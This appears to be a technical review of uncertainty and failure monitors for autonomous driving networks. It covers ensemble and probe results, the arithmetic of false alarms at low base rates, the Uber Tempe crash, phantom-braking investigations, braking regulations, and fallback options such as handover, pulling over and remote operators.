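They compared uncertainty with two other monitors. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images unlike its training set poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests unfamiliar conditions. ThirdEye checks maps of which pixels influence the steering for unusual patterns. The table averages the three sets of simulations.

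| Monitor | Precision | Recall 1 s before failure | 2 s before | 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79% | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 94% | 79% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 93% | 89% | 82% |

Grewal and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study in the same simulator, consider three seconds of warning enough to avoid a failure at the simulated car's speed of 30 mph. The ensembles did well by that standard. An ensemble of five needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, because each network is tiny.

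The averages hide large differences between conditions. In extreme weather, the ensemble of five caught every failure up to three seconds ahead, but more than half of its alarms were false (42% precision). One likely explanation is that a snowy night looks unfamiliar for the whole lap, which would keep the alarm on almost constantly. Such an alarm catches every failure but doesn't show the driver which bend is dangerous. The abstract's claim that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms" holds in extreme weather only for the impractical ensemble of 50. In milder weather, the ensemble of five had much better precision, but it caught only 70% of failures three seconds ahead.

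The results probably overstate how well all the monitors perform, because the table shows each one at the threshold that worked best on these same failures. Grewal and colleagues also don't report false positive rates. They write in one passage that they counted false alarms on normal laps, but in another they attribute the low precision to measuring it in abnormal conditions, so readers can't convert the precision figures into false alarms per hour.

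It is also unclear which network's uncertainty the researchers measured. They took the drives from earlier work but had to retrain DAVE-2 for the dropout and ensemble versions, so the scores apparently came from networks that were not driving. If so, a rise in variance meant that the view had become unusual, perhaps because the car was drifting towards the edge, and not that the driving network was uncertain. That could still be a useful alarm, but it is weaker evidence that a network's own uncertainty predicts its failures.

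### When the alarm works the brakes

None of the monitors in that study could slow the car. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested one that could, on a much more capable driving network and on routes with other traffic. The paper presents a supervision system for end-to-end driving networks and compares it in CARLA with several alternatives, including this uncertainty monitor. The driving network, SparseDriveV2, scores many candidate paths. The monitor measures how evenly the scores of the top 32 paths are spread and how narrowly the best path beats the runner-up. After three high readings in a row, the car begins to slow down, and it stops if the alarm lasts.

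Adding this monitor reduced the number of routes the car finished without a collision or other serious infraction from 102 to 74, out of 160. The driving score, which gives credit for partial progress, hardly changed, going from 66.7 to 67.6. The success rate fell most on unfamiliar routes, from 53% to 33%, although a warning about unfamiliar situations should be most useful there.

The test used one run per route, and the researchers who ran it had a competing system to promote. They let the car brake only if braking scored higher than the original plan on a separate check, so some correct warnings had no effect. Two braking rules that don't use the network's uncertainty also lowered success, to 56% and 49%, which suggests that much of the harm came from braking in the wrong place or failing to start moving again.

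*Centaur* (2025) found the same conflict on recorded driving scenes. Its best uncertainty measure flagged 62.8% of the scenes in which the planner would score zero. But switching to a cautious fallback path lowered the overall score whichever measure triggered it, and the score fell further as the monitor caught more failures. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported a more favourable result. Its planner generates a set of possible paths in CARLA, and a simple rule based on uncertainty improved the planner's driving score by 1.7%.

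High uncertainty can predict real failures, yet the obvious response to it can still make the driving worse. A monitor's AUROC alone is therefore a poor guide to whether installing it would help.

### How early the warning comes

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, measured warning time for three end-to-end driving models in CARLA. Their monitor is a small probe that reads a model's internal features. It is trained on recorded failures, so its score predicts failure rather than estimating uncertainty. It predicts whether the car will collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds. For comparison, they scored how much the car's plans and controls had recently changed.

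| Driving model | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of changing plans | Failures the probe warned of | Average warning time for those failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 50% | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 0.87 | 0.75 | 73% | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 0.85 | 0.81 | 71% | 1.7 s |

The last two columns use thresholds with a false positive rate of up to 5%. Liang and colleagues report an average warning time that counts missed failures as zero, and dividing it by the share of failures caught gives the times in the table. These times are just long enough for an emergency stop at 50 km/h but far too short at motorway speed. Warnings given more than two seconds before a failure were not counted, so the true times may be longer.

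The shares of failures caught overstate how well the monitors predict failure, because random alarms would also catch many. Two seconds is 40 simulator steps. If each step were independent, a monitor that raised random alarms at 5% of steps would raise at least one before $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87%, of failures. Real scores change more slowly, so the share caught by chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Another monitor in the test had an AUROC of 0.50 on DriveTransformer, no better than chance, and still raised an alarm before 32% of failures.

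The share of individual pre-failure frames that a monitor flags is harder to inflate. The probe flagged 30% of them on DriveTransformer, 44% on UniAD and 56% on VAD. This is far better than the 5% expected from chance, but the probe still missed many frames just before a failure. Liang and colleagues also chose these thresholds on the test routes. When they chose them on separate routes, the score for changing plans warned of 60% of failures on DriveTransformer, compared with 44% for the probe.

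### Failures that leave uncertainty low

Sometimes a system misses a failure even though its network was not confident, because the uncertainty rose but stayed just below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught that failure. But the first crash predictions by Michelmore and colleagues contain errors that a lower threshold could hardly fix. Their threshold was already so low that 28% of ordinary moments exceeded it, so the 27% of pre-crash moments it missed had lower uncertainty than those ordinary moments.

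There is no general figure for how often uncertainty monitors miss failures. In the test by Grewal and colleagues, the ensemble of five networks gave no alarm three seconds ahead for 16% of failures, and the best measure in *Centaur* missed 37%, but the two tests used different tasks and thresholds. *AutoAgent0* describes two cases. In one, animals crossed the road and the uncertainty monitor never triggered. In the other, a pedestrian stood in the lane and uncertainty rose, but not for three readings in a row, and the car hit the pedestrian.

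That monitor measures how hard it is to choose between candidate paths, which helps to explain such cases. If the network has failed to detect the pedestrian, the choice to drive straight on is easy and the uncertainty is low. If the road is blocked and passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, the uncertainty is high although both choices are safe. As Michelmore and colleagues point out, this kind of high uncertainty is dangerous for a controller that averages its options, because the average of left and right leads straight into the obstacle. A planner that commits to one path avoids this problem.

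An ensemble measures disagreement instead, so it misses errors that all its members share, as in the curve-fitting test by Jiménez and colleagues.

A monitor trained on examples of danger can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict from one camera image whether a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, would still be close to its proper line up to 50 frames later. The car drove on a real indoor track about 20 metres long. The network's average AUROC was 0.94 in normal conditions. In the dark it fell to 0.68, and to 0.55 for predictions 50 frames ahead. The network also became overconfident in the altered conditions.

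This test used a physical vehicle, but the predictions did not control it, and driving a model car on an indoor track is very different from driving on a street. The studies of full driving systems described above all used simulators or recorded scenes.

### Errors that matter to the plan

A numerical example illustrates the objection by Chen and colleagues that uncertainty in perception is a poor guide to when a car should act differently. Suppose a detector gives a parked scooter in a side street a 50% chance of being a person, and a dark shape at the kerb ahead a 5% chance. The entropy is 1 bit for the scooter and 0.29 bits for the shape, so a threshold between the two would flag only the scooter. Suppose also that the planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to hitting a person and 5 to slowing down, and that the current path would hit the shape but passes nowhere near the scooter. Carrying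 on then has an expected penalty of 50 from the shape and 0 from the scooter. Since 50 is more than the penalty of 5 for slowing down, the car should slow down for the shape, even though the detector is more certain about it than about the scooter.

In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) built a monitor for forecasts of other road users. It works out how much better or worse a forecasting error makes the car's plan and raises an alarm only if the error is harmful. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) does something similar for perception. One module looks for signs of a fault and identifies the component responsible. The software then constructs plausible versions of the scene and raises an alarm if the car's plan is much riskier in those than in the scene as perceived.

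The idea is sound, but both methods predicted failures poorly when Liang and colleagues adapted them to their three end-to-end models. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 for the perception method and from 0.50 to 0.64 for the forecasting method. This is weak evidence against either method, because the researchers who adapted them had a monitor of their own, and the failures included red-light violations and wrong turns, which a monitor of other road users is unlikely to predict.

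A harder problem is that the adapted perception method created its alternative scenes by varying the positions and paths of vehicles and people the driving model had already found. If the model has missed the woman between the vans, she is absent from every scene, and the plan looks safe in all of them. Weighting by consequences can remove alarms about harmless errors, but it cannot reveal a dangerous error unless other evidence, such as a disagreement between camera and radar, suggests that an object is missing.

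An experiment's definition of failure can also group harmless errors with dangerous ones. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) first defined a planning failure as a path that averaged more than two metres from the human driver's. By that definition, a car that waits safely at a junction where the human went ahead has failed. They therefore repeated their tests with other definitions, including coming too close to other road users and touching the edge of the road.

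### Simpler detectors

Other signals can be easier to obtain than uncertainty estimates and better at detecting problems. Mao and colleagues tested which scores could distinguish normal DonkeyCar drives from drives with darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle, or processing delays. The highest softmax score and the entropy both had an average AUROC of 0.54, and dropout did slightly worse than chance at 0.49, while reconstruction error reached 0.83.

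It even detected the steering and delay problems, at 0.81, although these don't alter the camera, because a car that steers badly soon drifts to places on the track that the training images rarely show.

This seems to contradict Grewal and colleagues, whose ensembles beat reconstruction error overall, but Mao and colleagues did not test ensembles, and they tested whether a score could recognise altered conditions rather than predict a failure. These are different tasks because a car can drive well in fog or leave the road in sunshine. Reconstruction error, which SelfOracle uses, is good at detecting unusual weather but poor at detecting a faulty driving network in good weather. With the mutant networks in sunny weather, SelfOracle's average recall was only 57%, compared with 92% for the ensemble of five. In extreme weather, SelfOracle's recall was 95%, nearly as high as the ensemble's, and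 its precision was 72%, compared with 42% for the ensemble.

Advani and colleagues tested an even simpler alternative on recorded drives with VAD, one of the models that Liang and colleagues tested. A monitor that used VAD's internal planning features predicted large deviations from the human driver's path with an AUROC of 0.87. Another monitor, which used only the car's motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and VAD's planned path, reached 0.92, and adding the internal features didn't clearly improve it. This comparison favours the simpler monitor because the deviation is calculated from the planned path, but the internal features also added nothing measurable under the other definitions of failure.

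This monitor may have learned, in large part, that some manoeuvres are harder than others. A car about to turn sharply at high speed is more likely to end up far from the human path than a car waiting at a red light, and that can be predicted without an uncertainty estimate, from the speed, the command and the planned path, which the car's software already has. A fair test would therefore measure how much an uncertainty estimate improves on predictions made from those inputs alone. Most of the studies that recommend uncertainty as a warning signal, including those by Michelmore and colleagues and by Grewal and colleagues, do not make that comparison.

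## Rare failures and false alarms

Researchers usually test monitors on drives with many failures. Dangerous failures are rare on real roads, so even a very good monitor can raise mostly false alarms.

### One failure in 10,000 hours

Suppose a car's perception fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours of driving, and a monitor checks it once a second, or 36 million times per failure. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm at 0.1% of ordinary checks. That false alarm rate is ambitious, since the probe that Liang and colleagues tested on three driving models had a false positive rate of up to 5%.

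In 10,000 hours this monitor raises 36,000 false alarms, or 3.6 an hour, and on average 0.95 real ones. About 1 alarm in 38,000 is real. In general, for a monitor with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, and failures at a share $\pi$ of all checks (the base rate),

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of a failure by $r/f$, which is 950. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 in 36 million.

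To cut false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, the monitor needs a false positive rate of about 2.8 in 10 million. If it still catches 95% of failures, about 9% of its alarms are real.

Engineers can check the false alarm rate fairly easily. About 3,000 hours without a false alarm would give them 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per 1,000 hours. Checking recall on real roads is much harder, because collecting 20 failures would take about 200,000 hours.

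### Alarms that come in runs

The calculation treats every second as a separate chance of error, but successive frames look alike. A plume of steam that confuses the network now will probably still confuse it a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of leading straight to another, they come in runs of ten on average, and the 3.6 false alarms an hour become one run about every 2.8 hours. If the car treats each run as a single alarm, about 1 in 3,800 alarms is real, which is ten times the proportion without grouping but still very low.

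Correlation also weakens the common remedy of waiting for several alarms in a row before reacting. If checks were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 280,000 hours. When false alarms come in runs like these, 81% of the runs last at least three checks, so the car would still react to a false alarm about every 3.4 hours. Waiting would also delay its reaction to a real alarm by two seconds.

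False alarms can also cluster by place. One driver may get an alarm under the same bridge every morning while another never gets any. Engineers can find and fix a repeatable error like this more easily, but the average false-alarm rate across all cars doesn't show how annoying it is for the affected driver.

### How many false alarms are worth it

Decision theory offers a reply to these discouraging numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that a failure is coming, $H$ the harm that the fallback would avoid if it is, and $C$ the cost of the fallback. The car should act when

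$$pH>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{H}$$

If a needless slowdown does a thousandth as much harm as a missed failure, a 0.1% probability of failure justifies slowing down. A monitor with 999 false alarms for every real one would then cause as much harm as it prevents, so low precision alone does not make a monitor useless. At this ratio, slowdowns triggered by the monitor with 3.6 false alarms an hour do about 38 times as much harm as they prevent. The monitor whose alarms are real 9% of the time prevents far more harm than its slowdowns cause.

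Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also lowers recall below 95%. Suppose the monitor's scores follow a bell curve in ordinary moments and, just before a failure, a second curve of the same width centered 4.7 standard deviations higher. One threshold then gives the original 95% recall and 0.1% false-alarm rate. The table compares this threshold with two higher ones, counting each slowdown as a loss of 1 and each failure caught as a gain of 1,000.

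| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Real alarms | Net gain per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 3.6 an hour | 1 in 38,000 | −35,000 |
| Act when $p$ exceeds 0.1% | 56% | One in 120 hours | 1 in 150 | +480 |
| One false alarm per 1,000 hours | 39% | One in 1,000 hours | 1 in 26 | +380 |

The best threshold under these assumptions misses 44% of failures, and more than 99% of its alarms are false. The strictest threshold has the highest precision but a smaller net gain. Real scores are unlikely to follow such neat curves, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off.

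If the car only eases off the accelerator instead of braking, and this does a hundred-thousandth as much harm as a missed failure, the best threshold in the same example catches 87% of failures, with a false alarm about every two hours. A car could therefore ease off at a low threshold and brake only at a higher one.

The rule is hard to apply because someone has to put values on $H$ and $C$, and the software needs a reliable estimate of $p$ even when $p$ is very low. $H$ is only the harm that the fallback prevents, so if the alarm comes so late that slowing down prevents half the harm, the required probability doubles. $C$ includes any danger that the slowdown itself creates. For $p$, telling a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% chance takes thousands of alarms with known outcomes.

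### The one-second delay in Tempe

Uber's engineers made this kind of trade-off in the test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe. The NTSB published a record of how the software labelled her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
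| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between staying still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her tracking history. It could then predict her direction only from a typical goal for the new label, such as following the lane, until that label had lasted long enough to build up a new history.

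At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation needing braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. This triggered a one-second delay, which Uber had added because it feared false alarms. During the delay the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she got no alert when the delay began.

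After the one-second delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. If braking could build up no faster than 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, or about 24 mph with the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later.

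The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since developers expect errors in an experimental system. It objected to combining the delay with a design that didn't brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 of them, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

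Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. By then its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so that result is weak evidence about roads like the one in Tempe, where the car had been going about 44 mph.

The crash shows that fear of false alarms can lead engineers to suppress a correct one. It is not evidence about calibrated uncertainty estimates, because the NTSB's account of the software mentions none and the suppressed alarm concerned a predicted collision rather than uncertainty about an object's label.

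A rule to brake for objects whose labels kept changing might have helped. When the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with the slow build-up of braking. But engineers can't judge such a rule without knowing how often the labels of harmless objects change on an ordinary drive, and the NTSB did not publish a count.

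### Cars that brake for nothing

Ordinary cars show what false alarms cost. Many have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision, and some brake when nothing is there. Drivers call this phantom braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has investigated several makers over it:

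- **Nissan:** By 2019 more than 840 drivers of the Rogue had complained, and Claims Journal (2019) reported 14 crashes and five injuries linked to the problem. Nissan offered a free software update.
- **Honda:** An investigation that began in 2024 covered 250,712 vehicles. According to Claims Journal (2024), it followed 46 complaints, including three reports of crashes or fires and two of injuries. The agency later upgraded the investigation, as TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* describes.
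- **Freightliner:** Just 18 complaints were enough to start an investigation of about 250,000 trucks, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking*.

The largest case involved milder braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Teslas that slowed without reason while cruise control or Autopilot was on, a problem the agency distinguishes from emergency braking. The agency counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override it. The agency identified no crashes. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The agency closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said it had not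 ruled out a defect.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly, because most drivers probably never file one and news coverage prompts others to. Still, thousands of Tesla reports involved no crash, while some 840 Nissan complaints included 14 crashes, which suggests that $C$ depends heavily on how hard the car brakes.

Fleet size makes the problem worse. If each of the 695,000 Teslas drove 300 hours a year with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a driver would experience needless braking about once every three years, but across the fleet it would happen more than 200,000 times a year.

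These cases show that a carmaker risks complaints, an investigation and possibly a recall when it adds another reason to brake, although the public accounts don't link the braking to a network's uncertainty estimate.

### Tests for needless braking

In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that requires automatic emergency braking in new light vehicles and limits needless braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out two tests for needless braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes at roadworks, and in the other it passes between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. The system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking in both tests.

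Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash. Some carmakers and suppliers opposed the tests altogether. One industry group argued that engineers could program a car to pass any specific test, and others said that two scenarios are a poor guide to false alarms on real roads. NHTSA agreed that the tests are only a baseline but kept them because both scenarios had caused trouble for earlier systems. It also warned that excessive false braking may count as a safety defect even in a car that passes the tests.

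The industry has a good point about real roads. The car does both tests with and without the driver braking, and each run starts when it is five seconds from the steel plate or the parked cars, so the runs total about 20 seconds. If these obstacles were no more confusing than ordinary road, a monitor with 3.6 false alarms an hour would get through all the runs without one about 98% of the time. Passing therefore doesn't establish that a monitor has a low false alarm rate, though the tests can catch a known weakness.

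The rule also requires cars to avoid touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead in every run of the crash tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, proposed allowing some contact with the pedestrian dummy above 30 km/h, arguing that this would reduce false alarms. NHTSA refused, saying that hitting a pedestrian is unacceptable at any speed. The Alliance also argued that systems built to the new standard would cause more rear-end collisions, according to Automotive Fleet.

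The dispute is still open. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 and asked for data on false braking and its risks (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

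### Raised thresholds and ignored alarms

Engineers see false alarms far more often than missed failures. On ten test cars that each drive eight hours a day, the original monitor from the table would raise 288 false alarms a day and miss a failure about once in 2,500 days. If the team raises the threshold to allow one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it sees one about every 12 days. The team would notice that improvement within a day. The monitor would also miss 12 times as many failures, but the first miss would still take about 200 days, on average, to occur.

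A safety driver similarly gets about 29 false alarms in an eight-hour shift, at 3.6 an hour, and a real one about once in 1,300 shifts, or more than five years of work. After checking thousands of false alarms, the driver has good reason to expect the next one to be false and may stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue, and it can cancel out the benefit of an accurate monitor. If the monitor catches 95% of failures but the driver acts on only one alarm in five, the driver acts on only 19% of failures.

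Drivers of private cars can also switch off a system that annoys them. Standard No. 127 will largely prevent this for emergency braking. It bans an off switch except in police vehicles, allows deactivation in a few situations such as towing, and generally requires the system to come back on at the next start.

Getting rid of false alarms would not make people reliable supervisors. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare, a problem known as automation complacency. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safeguards against complacency as a contributing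 factor.

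## What a system can do when it is unsure

An accurate alarm helps only if the car has a safer option than carrying on, and it does not always have one. It can slow down, steer wider, hand over to a driver, ask a remote operator, pull over or stop, but each of these takes time and distance, and most depend on the sensors and networks that are in doubt.

### Slowing down and steering wider

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², and it has to stay in its lane throughout. If fog or glare prevents the camera from detecting the lane markings, the software needs a lidar, a detailed map or the camera's last good image. A heading error of half a degree would move the car 1.3 metres to the side over 150 metres, which is more than the 0.75 metres that a 2-metre-wide car has on each side in a 3.5-metre lane.

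Braking also puts the car behind at risk. Suppose that car follows one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the automated car stops at 3 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a crash by braking at 3.3 m/s². If it stops at 7 m/s², the driver behind needs 9.1 m/s², which is near the limit of good tyres on a dry road. So an automated car can brake gently without knowing much about the traffic behind it, but it needs reliable rear sensors before it brakes hard for a detection it is unsure of.

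Slowing down without stopping is often enough. Going from 30 to 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds and 83 metres at the same gentle rate, and it cuts the braking distance of a later emergency stop at 6 m/s² from 75 to 33 metres. It also gives the network more frames of the object it is unsure about. Slowing down requires less from perception than any other response, because the software doesn't have to know what the object is. But a car should not slow down when it is halfway across a railway crossing or joining a motorway.

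A car needs free space on the other side to steer wider. Shah and colleagues' method adds almost 2.5 metres of clearance when the estimated position of the woman between the vans has a standard deviation of one metre. On a street with one lane each way, that would take the car over the centre line, so the perception system has to rule out oncoming traffic. If it can't, the car can only slow down.

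### Handing over to a driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The regulation's examples of unplanned reasons for a demand include roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings. A network is likely to be uncertain in these conditions, but the regulation describes the conditions, not the network's estimate of its uncertainty. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. A severe failure can trigger the manoeuvre without that wait.

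| Response from 30 m/s | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 20 m/s at 3 m/s² | 3.3 s | 83 m |
| Stop at 3 m/s² | 10 s | 150 m |
| Driver takes over after ten seconds, speed unchanged | 10 s | 300 m |
| Driver never responds, then the car stops at 3 m/s² | 20 s | 450 m |
| Remote operator answers after 30 seconds, speed unchanged | 30 s | 900 m |

During a handover, the car may have to drive another 450 metres using the same uncertain perception that prompted it. This is acceptable if lane markings are fading or snow is starting to fall, but a handover takes too long to help if a pedestrian may step out in two seconds.

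The driver may also take over badly. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to newer UN rules (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under these proposals, the system would reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and could take control back if the driver was not controlling the car safely. If there was too little time for a handover, the car would go straight to its own fallback.

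### Pulling over or stopping in the lane

Regulation No. 157 lists several places where a car may stop: an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and its current lane. Stopping in a safer place generally requires the car to perceive more. To reach a hard shoulder from the middle lane, it has to find a gap in the traffic beside it, check that gap for a motorcycle and make sure the shoulder is empty. To stop in its own lane, it has to detect little more than the lane and what is behind it, but it then blocks traffic. Pulling over would be a poor response to the woman between the vans, because it would steer the car towards her.

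The newest international rules leave the choice of place open. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026. It is not in force yet. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States that belong to a different treaty.

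These rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance on the GlobalAutoRegs site, they set out when a car must reach it but not how or where. As a result, manufacturers have to report a car that fails to reach this condition when it needs to, but not one that stops in an unsafe place, and the regulation does not define an unsafe place. SAE, the engineering society that defined the widely used levels of driving automation, points this out in *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting duty. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not it has a human to fall back on. In September the United Kingdom still listed the definition of the condition among its open questions.

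Stopping can also conflict with what the authorities want. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives an example. If police close a freeway and divert a driverless truck, the detour may lie outside the truck's operational design domain. The truck may then have to go to a minimal risk condition while officers are trying to keep traffic moving.

### Asking a remote operator

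A remote operator needs a working radio link and usually sees the scene through the car's own cameras. If a pedestrian appears as a few dark pixels, the operator sees the same pixels, although a person may interpret them better. The operator's answer also comes too late for anything that moves quickly. Remote help is therefore best for stationary problems, such as a blocked lane or a broken traffic light, and the car needs somewhere to wait for the answer.

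European rules for fully automated vehicles allow a "remote intervention operator" to carry out the tasks of an on-board operator if it is safe to do so, but not to drive the vehicle (quoted by the French transport ministry's DGITM, 2024). The operator can therefore only advise the car, and cannot take over driving when it has no acceptable plan of its own.

The best-known test of remote help took place in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened nearly a third of the city and Waymo robotaxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that this is right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog,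 and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion.

Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests during early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that the cars would cross dark intersections "more decisively".

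This account comes from Waymo, which did not publish how many requests the cars made, how long they waited, or how often an operator rejected a car's plan. Dropping most of the requests would do little harm if operators nearly always agreed with the cars, but could be dangerous if they often caught mistakes. Waymo also did not explain whether a network's uncertainty triggers the requests. The blackout is therefore good evidence of what happens when a fallback becomes overloaded, but not of how good any network's uncertainty estimates are.

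### When many cars ask at once

Requests can quickly overload a fleet's operators. In a hypothetical fleet, 20 operators who take 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute, and 1,000 cars each meet one dark signal a minute. If 1% of these encounters lead to a request, the operators get 10 a minute and are idle three-quarters of the time. If 10% do, they get 100 a minute, and the queue grows by 60 a minute.

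The queue does not grow at that rate forever, because a car that is waiting meets no new signals. If $N$ is the number of cars, $q$ the share of signals that lead to a request and $c$ the number of requests the operators can answer in a minute, the number of waiting cars $Q$ changes each minute by

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=q(N-Q)-c$$

and levels off at $N-c/q$. In the example that is 600 cars. About 380 are stuck after ten minutes, and eventually 60% of the fleet is standing still, with each request taking 15 minutes to clear. The real result would probably be worse, since stuck cars block other traffic, including other robotaxis.

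On an ordinary day, the cars' problems are mostly unrelated. One car meets a fallen branch, another a badly parked lorry. If a thousand cars each have an independent 1% chance of needing help in a given minute, there are usually between 4 and 16 requests, and more than 40 would be extraordinary. But a power cut gives every car the same reason to be unsure at the same moment. Engineers who set staffing levels from months of ordinary driving would see no sign that 20 operators could be too few.

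Hiring enough operators for the worst case is expensive. To answer 100 requests a minute, the company needs at least 50 operators, but only about five would be busy on a normal day. If all the cars need help with the same problem, one answer can serve them all. Waymo's update does roughly this by sending cars information about the power cut, so they are less likely to need help at a dark signal. But a wrong answer would also reach every car at once.

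Reducing the fleet helps too. In the example, 400 cars would send 40 requests a minute, as many as the operators can handle. Withdrawing 600 cars before the outage would leave 400 in service, the same number that the overloaded system keeps moving, but the other 600 would be in depots instead of blocking the streets. Waymo attempted something similar in November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet and then paused the service at around 11 a.m. This was too late to keep one car from blocking a flooded intersection, and Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes several causing traffic jams.

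### Criticism and regulation after the blackout

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith cites the stalled cars as a reason to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under SAE's definitions, a level 4 system handles its own fallback, while a level 3 system relies on a person. Smith says a car is arguably level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane, where a human driver would not.

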